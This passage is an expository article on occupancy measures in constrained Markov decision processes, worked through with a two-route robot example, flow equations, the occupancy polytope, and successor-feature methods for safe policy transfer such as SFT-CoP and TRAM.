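# Occupancy Measures for Combining Task Reward and Safety Constraints

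## What is an occupancy measure?

An occupancy measure is a table of numbers that describes how a decision-making system behaves over time. For each situation the system can be in and each action available there, the table gives the share of time the system spends taking that action in that situation, with later moments counting for less than earlier ones. Operations researchers developed the idea around 1960 to plan inventories, and it is now common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. It is useful for safety because the system's expected success at its task and the expected harm it does along the way are both weighted sums of the table's entries. A designer can therefore look for the best performance within a limit on harm by solving a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem.

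### The decision model

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents a sequence of choices with partly random results. Feinberg and Shwartz describe a single step in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on MDPs. The system is in some state s, a decision-maker selects an action a and collects a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A starting distribution μ0 gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

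In a simple example, a robot starts at a junction J, where it can take the action "short" or "long". Short leads to a hazard corridor H, and long leads to a safe road L. From either place, the robot returns to J on the next step and chooses again. A step in the corridor earns a reward of 2, a step on the safe road earns 1, and a step at the junction earns nothing.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A policy is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state, and not on the time or the history. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that some authors reserve "stationary" for rules with no randomness. The broader sense, which allows randomness, is the useful one for safety limits. The robot has a real choice only at J, so the probability p of picking short there determines its stationary policy.

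Since the process can run forever, its rewards could add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The policy's return is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. For the robot, γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps after the start is multiplied by about 0.35.

Like reward, a cost c(s,a) assigns a number to each state and action. It measures one kind of harm, and a model can have several costs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cost that equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The robot's cost is similarly 1 for a step in the corridor and 0 for any other step. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, is an MDP in which the policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping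 each expected cost within its limit.

The last concept needed is the linear program (LP), the problem of choosing values for a list of unknowns to make one weighted sum of them as large as possible while other weighted sums stay equal to, or below, given numbers. These sums cannot include products of unknowns, so the policy's probabilities make poor unknowns. For example, if a route has two forks, and the policy takes the risky branch with probability p at the first and q at the second, the chance of taking both risky branches is the product pq. Using visit frequencies as the unknowns avoids such products.

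### The definition, worked out for the robot

Fix a policy and let s_t and a_t stand for the state and action at step t. The occupancy measure of the policy is

x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a at step t, multiplied by the discount for that step. The factor 1−γ makes the entries of x sum to 1. At each step, the probabilities of all state–action pairs sum to 1, so the entries of x sum to (1−γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …). The series equals 1/(1−γ), so the product is 1. No entry is negative, so x is a probability distribution over state–action pairs.

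Summing x(s,a) over actions gives the state's marginal, x(s) = Σ_a x(s,a), which is the discounted share of time spent in s regardless of the action. Under a stationary policy π, x(s,a) = x(s)π(a|s), meaning that the discounted share of time spent in s taking a is the share spent in s multiplied by the probability of choosing a there (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

The robot's occupancy measure takes only a few lines. It is at J at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, whatever it chooses, so

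x(J) = (1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 1/(1+γ) = 1/1.9 = 10/19 ≈ 0.526.

At steps 1, 3, 5 and so on it is in the corridor with probability p and on the safe road with probability 1−p. The discounted weight of the odd steps is

(1−γ)(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = γ/(1+γ) = 0.9/1.9 = 9/19 ≈ 0.474,

and splitting this weight by the robot's choice gives x(H) = (9/19)p ≈ 0.474p and x(L) = (9/19)(1−p) ≈ 0.474(1−p). The three shares add up to 1 for every p. Splitting x(J) between the two actions completes the table.

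| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Cost | Occupancy x(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | short | H | 0 | 0 | 0.526p |
| J | long | L | 0 | 0 | 0.526(1−p) |
| H | return | J | 2 | 1 | 0.474p |
| L | return | J | 1 | 0 | 0.474(1−p) |

The entry for H is exactly 0.9 times the entry for taking short at J, because the robot can enter the corridor only by that action and arrives one step later, which adds one discount factor of 0.9. The flow equations express the same kind of balance for every state of any MDP.

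The robot spends every second step at the junction, but x(J) is more than one half because the robot starts there and discounting gives earlier steps more weight. As γ approaches 1, the share 1/(1+γ) falls towards one half. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports the same effect in a model of engine replacement that starts with a good machine. The discounted shares of its two states are 0.6897 and 0.3103, compared with long-run shares of 0.6667 and 0.3333 without discounting.

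Few models alternate as neatly as the robot, so summing the infinite series state by state is usually inconvenient. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) uses the matrix form. Let P_π be the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under π. The row of state shares is then (1−γ) μ0 (I − γP_π)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and the inverse equals the series I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. For a finite MDP, computing this row means solving a set of linear equations, one per state.

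### Discounting as a chance of stopping

We can interpret "discounted share of time" more concretely by imagining that the process stops with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the state and action. Step t then takes place with probability γ^t, so the expected total of undiscounted rewards until the process stops equals the expected total of discounted rewards when it runs forever. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) states this identity and traces it to Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs.

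The stopping time also lets us interpret x as a probability. Let T be the last step before the process stops. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this random time, for which Pr(T = t) = (1−γ)γ^t. These probabilities are the weights in the definition of x, so x(s,a) is the probability that the system is in state s taking action a on its last step. If the robot ran 1,000 times with p = 0.5, and each run had a one-in-ten chance of ending after every step, about 526 runs would end at the junction, 237 in the corridor and 237 on the safe road.

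A run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 10 for the robot. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls a span of this order the effective horizon, beyond which steps add little to the total. The effective horizon helps in choosing γ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead, which is very short for a vehicle or a power plant.

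*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proposes that engineers treat the discount factor γ as a rough model of how long equipment will last, rather than merely as a device for keeping sums finite. Its example is a process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or about 175,200 hours. Setting γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The choice of γ matters more when safety is involved than for reward alone, because γ reduces the weight of late harm as well as late rewards.

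The stopping interpretation holds only if the chance of stopping does not depend on what the system does, so it does not cover a crash that ends the robot's run. A model with crashes needs a separate "crashed" state, which the robot enters with some probability and never leaves.

### Two scales for one measure

Without the factor 1−γ, the same sum gives the expected number of visits before the process stops. The figure for the robot's corridor is then 4.74p instead of 0.474p, so a robot that always picks short passes through the corridor an average of 4.74 times per run. The entries of the whole table add up to 1/(1−γ), or 10, which is the expected length of a run.

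Limits have to move with the scale. Let B be the most that the expected total discounted cost may be. The total is Σ c(s,a)x(s,a)/(1−γ), so the limit on the occupancy-weighted average Σ c(s,a)x(s,a) is

b = (1−γ)B.

If the robot's owner tolerates two corridor visits per run on average, then B = 2 and b = 0.2, so the robot may spend at most a fifth of its discounted time in the corridor. The two limits impose the same restriction on p.

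Authors differ on which scale they use, and the name of the object is no guide. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) includes the factor, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) likewise describes a normalised frequency. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, count expected visits instead, in a setting where some policies never stop and their counts can be infinite. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) leaves the factor out as well. There one can tell from the linear program, whose balance equations contain the starting distribution at full weight and not multiplied by 1−γ. (That paper also writes its constraints as floors and not ceilings, so a reader who copies its formulas has a sign to check too.)

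Either scale works if used consistently, but Kushwaha and colleagues mix the two. They define x with the factor 1−γ, and the balance equations in their linear program make x sum to 1. Yet they equate Σ x(s,a)r(s,a) with the full discounted return and Σ x(s,a)c(s,a) with the full discounted cost, when each sum is 1−γ times that total.

Confusing the two scales doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same constant, but it does change what the limit allows. With B = 2, the correctly scaled limit lets the robot pick short at most about 42% of the time. If the 2 is left unchanged in a program whose x sums to 1, the constraint becomes 0.474p ≤ 2, which every policy satisfies, so the robot may use the corridor on every trip. The opposite mistake, applying b = 0.2 to the expected number of visits, would let it pick short at most about 4%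 of the time. The two scales differ by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and about 500,000 at γ = 0.999998. Multiplying the limit by 1−γ fixes the error, as does dropping that factor from both the definition and the balance equations.

### Origins

Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, credit d'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne, who all published on the subject in 1960, with bringing linear programming to MDPs. D'Epenoux treated the discounted case, and an English account followed in d'Epenoux (1963), *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*. De Ghellinck and Manne worked with long-run averages. Manne (1960), *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, used inventory control as an example. In the abstract of his earlier working paper, Manne (1959), *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, the unknowns are the joint probabilities x_ij of being in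 state i and making decision j, which form an undiscounted occupancy measure. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre remark that the first papers instead derived the linear program by rewriting the equations for the best value attainable from each state, but Manne's abstract doesn't fit that account well. Derman (1962), *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, showed that linear programs yield the optimal rules for several control problems with finitely many states and decisions, and his 1970 book has a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints. The standard treatment of the constrained case is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which characterised the set of occupation measures that policies can achieve and used it to turn the control problem into a linear program.

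## How can the same visit frequencies describe both task success and safety?

One occupancy measure is enough to score a policy on its task and on each kind of harm, because expected reward and every expected cost are weighted sums of the measure's entries. The proof only requires changing the order of two sums.

### One table, several weighted sums

Let J_r be the expected total of discounted rewards. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of r(s,a) times the probability of being in s and taking a at that step. Discounting each step and adding them up gives

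J_r = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a).

Since r(s,a) does not depend on t, it can move outside the sum over time once the two sums change places:

J_r = Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a).

We can change the order of summation because rewards in a finite MDP are bounded. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the absolute values of all the terms add up to at most R/(1−γ), so the order doesn't affect the total. When the reward also depends on the next state, r(s,a) is its average over next states.

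The argument doesn't depend on r measuring success, so we can replace r with a cost c and get J_c = (1/(1−γ)) Σ x(s,a)c(s,a), with the same x. The result also holds for undiscounted episodes of fixed length, where the occupancy measure has a separate table for each step. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study this setting and write every reward and every cost as a weighted sum of the entries in these tables.

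For the robot at the junction, the average reward is 2 × 0.474p + 1 × 0.474(1−p) = 0.474(1+p), and the average cost is 0.474p. Dividing both by 1−γ = 0.1 gives expected discounted totals of 4.74(1+p) for reward and 4.74p for cost.

### Features and their expectations

A realistic model has too many states for anyone to assign rewards and costs one by one. Designers instead describe each state and action by a short list of measurements, or features, and stack them into a vector φ(s,a). Some entries describe the task, such as parcels delivered, and others describe safety:

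- An indicator of a forbidden zone works like the robot's corridor cost, and its average is the discounted share of time spent in the zone.
- Speed near people equals the robot's speed when someone is within, say, two metres, and 0 otherwise.
- Energy use can be a quadratic function of the motor commands. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, list such a budget among the risks that are linear in the occupancy measure.

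The feature expectations of a policy are the averages Σ x(s,a)φ(s,a), one number per feature. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = w_r·φ(s,a), and the cost is another, c(s,a) = w_c·φ(s,a). Then

Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) = w_r · Σ x(s,a)φ(s,a) and Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) = w_c · Σ x(s,a)φ(s,a).

With ten features, ten numbers are enough to score a policy under any reward or cost of this form, including ones devised after the policy was trained. Scoring no longer requires the full table x.

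The choice of feature determines which behaviours count as equally bad. If the feature is "speed near people", a robot that spends 10% of its time near people at 0.5 metres per second has an average of 0.05, the same as one that spends 5% at 1 metre per second. A designer who considers the second robot more dangerous should use squared speed, which gives averages of 0.025 and 0.05. Both versions are linear in the visit frequencies x, because squaring the speed changes only the fixed numbers that multiply them.

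### The achievable pairs of reward and cost

Each of the robot's policies is a point on a graph with average cost on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical. As p increases from 0 to 1, the point (0.474p, 0.474(1+p)) moves along a straight line from (0, 0.474) to (0.474, 0.947), so reward rises by one unit for each unit of cost. The line reaches the cost limit b = 0.2 at p ≈ 0.42, where the reward is 0.674.

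Adding another route, a "medium" road M, turns the segment into a polygon. M takes as long as the other roads and has a reward of 1.8 and a cost of 0.3 per passage.

| Policy | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0 | 0.474 |
| Always medium | 0.142 | 0.853 |
| Always short | 0.474 | 0.947 |

These three points are the corners of a triangle, and policies that mix the routes fill in the rest. To see why mixing fills the gaps, imagine a robot that tosses a coin once, before it starts, and follows one of two policies for the whole run. Its visit frequencies are the average of the two policies' frequencies. Its reward and cost are therefore averages too, so its point lies midway between theirs, and a biased coin reaches any other point on the line joining them. (A stationary policy with the same frequencies exists as well, so the robot does not actually need to remember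 the coin.)

The same reasoning applies to any finite MDP. The occupancy measures form a polytope, whose equations the next section derives. Expected rewards and costs are weighted sums of these measures, so their achievable values also form a polytope. With one reward and one cost, it is a polygon, or a segment or point in degenerate cases. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the achievable values form a polytope for any number of discounted objectives, and shows that deterministic policies, which never randomise, attain all the corners. Li and colleagues prove that the reward vectors of the policies within the safety limits form a convex polytope, and note that convexity depends on allowing random choices. Without random choices, the original robot has only two stationary policies, and only the two endpoints of its line remain.

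### A limit or a penalty?

A common alternative to a limit is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight k and maximise r − kc. Both formulations use the same two sums, but they behave differently. For the two-route robot the penalised score is

0.474(1+p) − k × 0.474p = 0.474(1 + (1−k)p).

If the weight k is below 1, the best policy always chooses short, and if k is above 1, it always chooses long. At k = 1, all policies tie. So no weight makes p = 0.42, the best policy under the limit, the only optimal policy.

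With the medium road added, any penalty weight between about 0.29 and 2.67 selects the policy of always taking it, and weights outside that range select one of the other two corners. The limit b = 0.2 instead allows a mixture that takes the short road on about 17% of trips and the medium road on the rest, for a reward of 0.869. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, maximising a linear weighting always leads to a corner, although a policy on an edge between two efficient corners needs to randomise in only one state. All policies on the edge tie when the weight equals the limit's multiplier, so even that weight does not determine which of them to choose.

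With a fixed penalty, a change in the task reward can also change how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the owner of the two-route robot sets k = 1.5, which keeps it out of the corridor, and the reward for a step in the corridor later rises from 2 to 3. Always taking the short route then becomes optimal, and the average cost rises from 0 to 0.474 even though the safety term is unchanged. With the cost limit instead, p stays at 0.42. Li and colleagues point out more generally that including costs in a weighted objective does not ensure safety, because the result depends on the weights.

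Optimising reward first and discarding unsafe policies afterwards can leave no policy to use, even when a safe one exists. In the two-route robot example, the only policy that maximises reward always takes the short route. This policy exceeds the limit, and discarding it leaves no candidate, although another policy satisfies the limit with reward 0.674.

Penalties are still appropriate if a passage through the corridor causes wear worth a known sum and the reward is in the same currency. Subtracting that sum from the reward then expresses the owner's preferences exactly. A limit is suitable when someone has decided how much exposure is acceptable but not what a unit of it is worth.

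### Successor features

Feature expectations describe a whole run from the starting distribution. Choosing an action partway through requires the same information from the current state onwards. The successor features of a policy π provide it:

ψ(s,a) = the expected value of Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t), starting in s, taking a, and following π afterwards.

If φ has one indicator per state, ψ(s,a) lists the expected discounted visits to every state. This is the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended it to general features and continuous spaces. Averaging ψ over the starting states and first actions and multiplying by 1−γ gives the feature expectations.

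The successor features ψ(s,a) equal φ(s,a) plus γ times the expected ψ at the next state and action. Because of this recursion, algorithms that learn ordinary value functions can also learn ψ, with a vector in place of a single number. Once ψ is known, w_r·ψ(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from that state and action, and w_c·ψ(s,a) is the expected discounted cost. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes how to evaluate a stored policy directly in this way under any reward linear in the features.

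Take the two-route robot with p = 0.5 and two features, an indicator of the corridor and an indicator of the safe road. At the junction,

ψ(J, short) = (2.82, 1.92) and ψ(J, long) = (1.92, 2.82).

The reward weights (2, 1) give 7.56 for short and 6.66 for long. The cost weights (1, 0) give expected costs of 2.82 for short and 1.92 for long. Suppose repairs make the corridor safe and a rockfall makes the road hazardous, but the robot can still travel along both. The cost weights become (0, 1) and the expected costs swap, which the robot can compute without further experience. But if the rockfall blocked the road, the transition probabilities would change and the stored ψ would be wrong.

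Generalised policy improvement goes beyond re-evaluating old policies by combining a library of them into a new policy that can perform better. In each state, it computes, for every old policy and every action, the value of taking that action once and following that old policy afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest value. With exact values, the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as every policy in the library, but it may not be optimal. The guarantee covers only a single score, so combining policies by reward alone can break a safety limit.

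### SFT-CoP: estimating the penalty from old policies

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapted this procedure to constrained MDPs in an early method called SFT-CoP. Each task has its own reward weights and safety weights on shared features φ. The paper defines safety as a utility that must stay above a threshold. Rewritten in terms of costs, its rule picks the action and old policy with the highest value of w_r·ψ(s,a) − λ w_c·ψ(s,a), where λ is the estimated multiplier for the new task.

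The method estimates λ without training on the new task. It evaluates every old policy's reward and cost from the current state, finds the policy with the best penalised score, raises λ if that policy violates the limit, lowers it otherwise, and repeats. Steps of suitably shrinking size make λ converge to the right multiplier for mixtures of the old policies, provided that some mixture satisfies the limit. (Anyone copying the published update should note that it prints the reward value where the derivation calls for the safety value.)

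Feng and colleagues ran three simulations, each with ten independent runs:

- Four-Room is a 13 × 13 grid with traps and objects whose values change between tasks. The agent learned 128 tasks in sequence, with 20,000 steps on each.
- Reacher is a two-jointed robot arm with six unsafe discs, four training goals and eight test goals.
- A customised SafetyGym room has a 77-dimensional state and two buttons, one of them inside a trap. The buttons' rewards changed across four tasks.

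SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures among the transfer methods, which included one that added the cost to the reward and one that penalised variance in the return. The variance penalty made the agent avoid uncertain gains as well as uncertain harm in a version of Four-Room with objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time.

In Four-Room, fixing λ at 0, which ignores the cost, or at 1, which adds the cost directly to the reward, led to more failures than estimating λ. Random exploration caused many of the remaining failures, and when Feng and colleagues switched it off after task 64, failures almost stopped. They presented these results mostly as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them. The rule also picks a single action in each state, and on the two-route robot any fixed λ other than 1 would again mean always taking the short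 route or always taking the long one.

### TRAM: applying a new risk without retraining

TRAM, the method of Chehade and colleagues, is for cases where the hazard becomes known only after training and retraining is too slow or not allowed. It starts from a library of policies trained without any safety term, so that the library keeps routes that a cautious trainer might have removed. For each old policy j it estimates the occupancy measure x_j under the new conditions and computes one risk number ρ(x_j), such as a penalty that grows steeply as time in a danger zone nears a tolerance. The score of an action is then

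Q_j(s,a) − kρ(x_j),

where Q_j is the expected discounted reward for the new task, which successor features can supply, and k is a weight. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest score over all old policies.

The weakness of this rule is that its penalty depends on the old policy and not on the action. Suppose the two-route robot's library holds "always short" and "always long". Taking short once and then following always long is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 4.74 = 5.64, compared with 4.74 for always long. Both options are assigned the risk of always long, which is zero, so short scores higher. Short also scores higher when the scores are based on always short. The calculation is the same at every visit to the junction, so the robot takes the corridor on every trip, however large k is. SFT-CoP's rule avoids this because it penalises the cost of the action itself, and for λ above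 1 it picks long.

Chehade and colleagues call the rule a surrogate and do not claim that it enforces a hard limit. They note that switching between old policies can produce an occupancy measure unlike any in the library.

Even so, it reduced harm in their simulations. In Reacher, they trained four policies on different goals, then gave the arm a new goal and a barrier. The arm's tip entered the barrier in 26% of 100 trials, compared with 85% under reward-only transfer, and the arm finished only modestly farther from the goal. In Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated navigation benchmark, the agent hit a new circular barrier in 20.9% of 1,000 episodes, down from 50.2%.

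A separate Safety-Gymnasium test, with 39 old policies and a different goal, shows what is given up for safety. It compared TRAM with constrained PPO, a learning algorithm that trained directly on the new task for 750,000 steps (about 40 minutes) with a target hit rate of 10%.

| Method | Reached the goal | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, k = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
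| TRAM, k = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, k = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

At the two smaller weights, TRAM does worse than constrained PPO on both measures. In the last row, it hits the barrier less often but rarely finishes the task, so Chehade and colleagues' conclusion that neither method dominates holds only there. TRAM has the advantage of needing no training on the new task, although its risk estimates in this test required fresh simulated runs of each old policy. The test measured risk as the chance of hitting the barrier at least once, rather than the discounted share of time spent inside it.

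### What the features leave out

Every use of features above fails if the features are too coarse. If two states have the same features for every action, then w·φ is the same in both for any weights w, so no reward or cost built from φ can distinguish them. For example, suppose people work in one half of the corridor and the only feature is "in the corridor". Two policies that spend the same amount of time in the corridor then have the same feature expectations, even if one spends all of that time among the workers and the other never goes near them. The full occupancy measure distinguishes the two policies if the model treats the halves as separate states.

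An approximate cost helps only if it is close to the true cost everywhere. If w·φ differs from the true cost by at most ε in every state and action, the average costs also differ by at most ε, because the entries of x sum to 1. For a hazard with cost 1 in the workers' half and 0 in the other, the best single value for both halves is 0.5, so ε = 0.5, which is larger than the limit of 0.2. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees can extend to tasks outside the span of the features, but a guarantee about the total score cannot be used to tell which of two identical-looking states contains the workers.

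An agent that respects its safety limits gathers little data in forbidden areas, so its learned features can have gaps where safety depends on them. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, encountered this problem with SafeDSR, which learns φ, ψ and separate reward and cost weights. They trained it in a simulated maze with a diamond-shaped layout of costly cells, then inverted the layout so that the agent had to cross areas that were previously forbidden. Refitting only the reward and cost weights generally improved the routes. Training the whole system further tended to help when the features had first been trained on random observations from the maze, but sometimes made performance worse when they had not. Girstl and colleagues suggest that, without this earlier training, the agent had no good features for the areas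 it had avoided.

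## Which visit frequencies can a policy produce?

A policy can produce only some tables of frequencies. For example, the robot cannot spend half its time in the corridor and half on the safe road, because it has to pass through the junction between trips. These restrictions amount to one linear equation per state. Any non-negative table that satisfies the equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, so a designer can search over tables instead of policies.

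### The flow equations

The share of time spent in a state is x(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s). The term for t = 0 is (1−γ)μ0(s). At any later step, the system must have arrived from some state s′ after some action a′, so

Pr(s_t = s) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) Pr(s_{t−1} = s′, a_{t−1} = a′).

If we substitute this into the sum, take out one factor of γ and count time from the previous step, the remaining terms form another copy of x:

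Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ)μ0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

These are the flow equations. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) derive them the same way in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* and call them the Bellman flow equations. The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side adds the share that starts in s to the share that arrives from the previous step, reduced by one more factor of γ.

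The robot's table passes the check at all three states:

- At J, 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.474p + 0.474(1−p)) = 0.526.
- At H, 0.9 × 0.526p = 0.474p.
- At L, 0.9 × 0.526(1−p) = 0.474(1−p).

A table with x(H) = x(L) = 0.5 fails at J, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

The equations also imply that the entries sum to 1. Let X be the sum of all the entries. The transition probabilities out of each state–action pair sum to 1, so adding the equations over all states gives X = (1−γ) + γX, and therefore X = 1.

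### From frequencies back to a policy

Now suppose that someone hands us a non-negative table x that satisfies the flow equations, without saying where it came from. Define a stationary policy by

π(a|s) = x(s,a)/x(s), where x(s) = Σ_a x(s,a),

and choose any action wherever x(s) = 0. Then x(s′,a′) = x(s′)π(a′|s′) in every state, and the flow equations become an equation for the row of state shares alone:

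x = (1−γ)μ0 + γxP_π.

The equation's only solution is (1−γ)μ0(I − γP_π)⁻¹, the matrix form of the state shares under π. Multiplying each share by π(a|s) gives the original x(s,a), so x is the occupancy measure of π.

In a state with x(s) = 0, the formula gives 0/0. With discounting, x(s) is zero only if the policy has no chance of ever entering s, so the action there cannot affect x. The robot that always picks long never enters the corridor, so its table is the same whether its policy there is to walk or run. The choice can still matter if the model is wrong and the robot ends up in the corridor anyway, so it is safer to fill in a cautious action than to accept the software's default.

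The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) avoid the gap by giving every state a positive starting probability, which makes x(s) at least (1−γ)μ0(s). The robot always starts at J, so its μ0 does not meet this condition, and changing μ0 to meet it would change the average costs.

### Memory adds no new frequencies

The derivation of the flow equations did not assume a stationary policy, so they also hold for a policy whose actions depend on the time step, the history or a coin tossed at the start. Applying the formula for π to that policy's table of visit frequencies gives a stationary policy with the same table.

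For example, suppose the robot alternates between the two routes, starting with the short one. The discounted share of its junction visits at which it picks the short route is 1/(1+γ²) = 1/1.81 ≈ 0.552. A robot that picks the short route with probability 0.552 on every trip has the same occupancy measure. The share is above one half because the alternating robot takes the short route first and discounting gives earlier visits more weight. It depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.5 it would be 0.8.

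The alternating robot never uses the corridor on two trips in a row, while the stationary robot does so on about 31% of consecutive pairs of trips. The two robots have the same expected reward and cost, but they can differ in other risks.

In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman prove the result for infinite state and action spaces, with or without discounting, provided that the state–action pairs can be divided into countably many groups, each with a finite expected number of visits. Discounting guarantees this condition. Without discounting, the condition can fail, and there may then be no stationary policy with the same visit frequencies as the original policy. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved even the finite discounted case before. However, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel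 state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with a 1988 proof for discounted models with general state spaces.

The result also covers a learning system that changes its policy between episodes. Randomly picking one of the system's policies at the start of an episode is itself a policy with memory, so Laroche and colleagues conclude that a single stationary policy can reproduce the frequencies in the collected data.

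So different policies can produce the same table x. Two stationary policies do so exactly when they agree in every state with positive visit frequency in x, and many policies with memory can produce that x as well.

### The occupancy polytope

The flow equations are linear, so if two tables satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex. This set, called the occupancy polytope, is also bounded, because the entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and it has flat boundaries, because each one comes from a condition x(s,a) ≥ 0.

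With n states and m actions in each, the table has nm entries, which must satisfy n independent flow equations. If every state is reachable, the polytope has dimension n(m−1), which is also the number of free probabilities in a stationary policy. For the two-route robot, four entries and three equations leave one dimension, so the polytope is a line segment with p as its coordinate. The medium road adds two entries and one equation, which makes the polytope a triangle.

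*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) compares this polytope with the set of stationary policies. If every policy visits every state, the two have the same arrangement of corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces. For example, with two states and two actions in each, the policies form a square and the occupancy measures form a quadrilateral. If some policies never visit a state, a face of the policy set can map to a lower-dimensional face of the polytope.

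The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A corner is a point of the polytope that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope.

First, let x come from a deterministic policy, and suppose that x is a weighted average of y and z, with both weights positive. Wherever x(s,a) = 0, y(s,a) and z(s,a) must also be 0, because neither can be negative. So in any state with positive visit frequency under y or z, the only action taken is the one the policy chooses there. The same policy therefore generates all three tables, so y = z = x. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a similar proof.

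Conversely, suppose a policy with occupancy measure x randomises in some state s that it visits. This policy is a mixture of two policies that behave identically everywhere except at s, where one always takes a particular action and the other never does. Müller and Montúfar show that mixing two policies that differ in only one state moves the occupancy measure along a straight line. The measure x lies strictly between the ends of that line, so it is not a corner.

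*Linear Programming Methods* reaches the same conclusion by counting. A corner of a set defined by n linear equations and non-negativity constraints has at most n positive entries. If every state has a positive share of time, each of the n states needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one.

A weighted sum of the entries always has a maximum at a corner, which is why an MDP without safety limits has an optimal policy that never randomises. An MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has 2^20, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies, so the polytope can have up to that many corners, but the flow equations describe all of it with 20 equations in 40 unknowns. Safety limits cut the polytope and create new corners. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) uses the fact that an optimal policy can be found by searching only the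 corners of the reduced polytope.

### Averaging policies is not averaging frequencies

Suppose a robot stands at the entrance of a corridor and must choose "forward" twice to reach the end, once at the entrance and once in the middle. If it chooses "stop" at either point, it leaves for good. We can compare two policies, one that always chooses forward and one that never does.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that moves the robot forward with probability 1/2 at each point, so the robot reaches the end with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives the visit frequencies of a robot that tosses a coin once at the start and follows one of the two policies throughout. That robot reaches the end with probability 1/2. The table shows the frequencies for γ = 0.9. Once the robot reaches the end or "outside", it stays there.

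| State and action | Always forward | Never forward | Average of the two occupancies | Occupancy of the averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance, forward | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entrance, stop | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle, forward | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| Middle, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| End | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.2025 |
| Outside | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.6525 |

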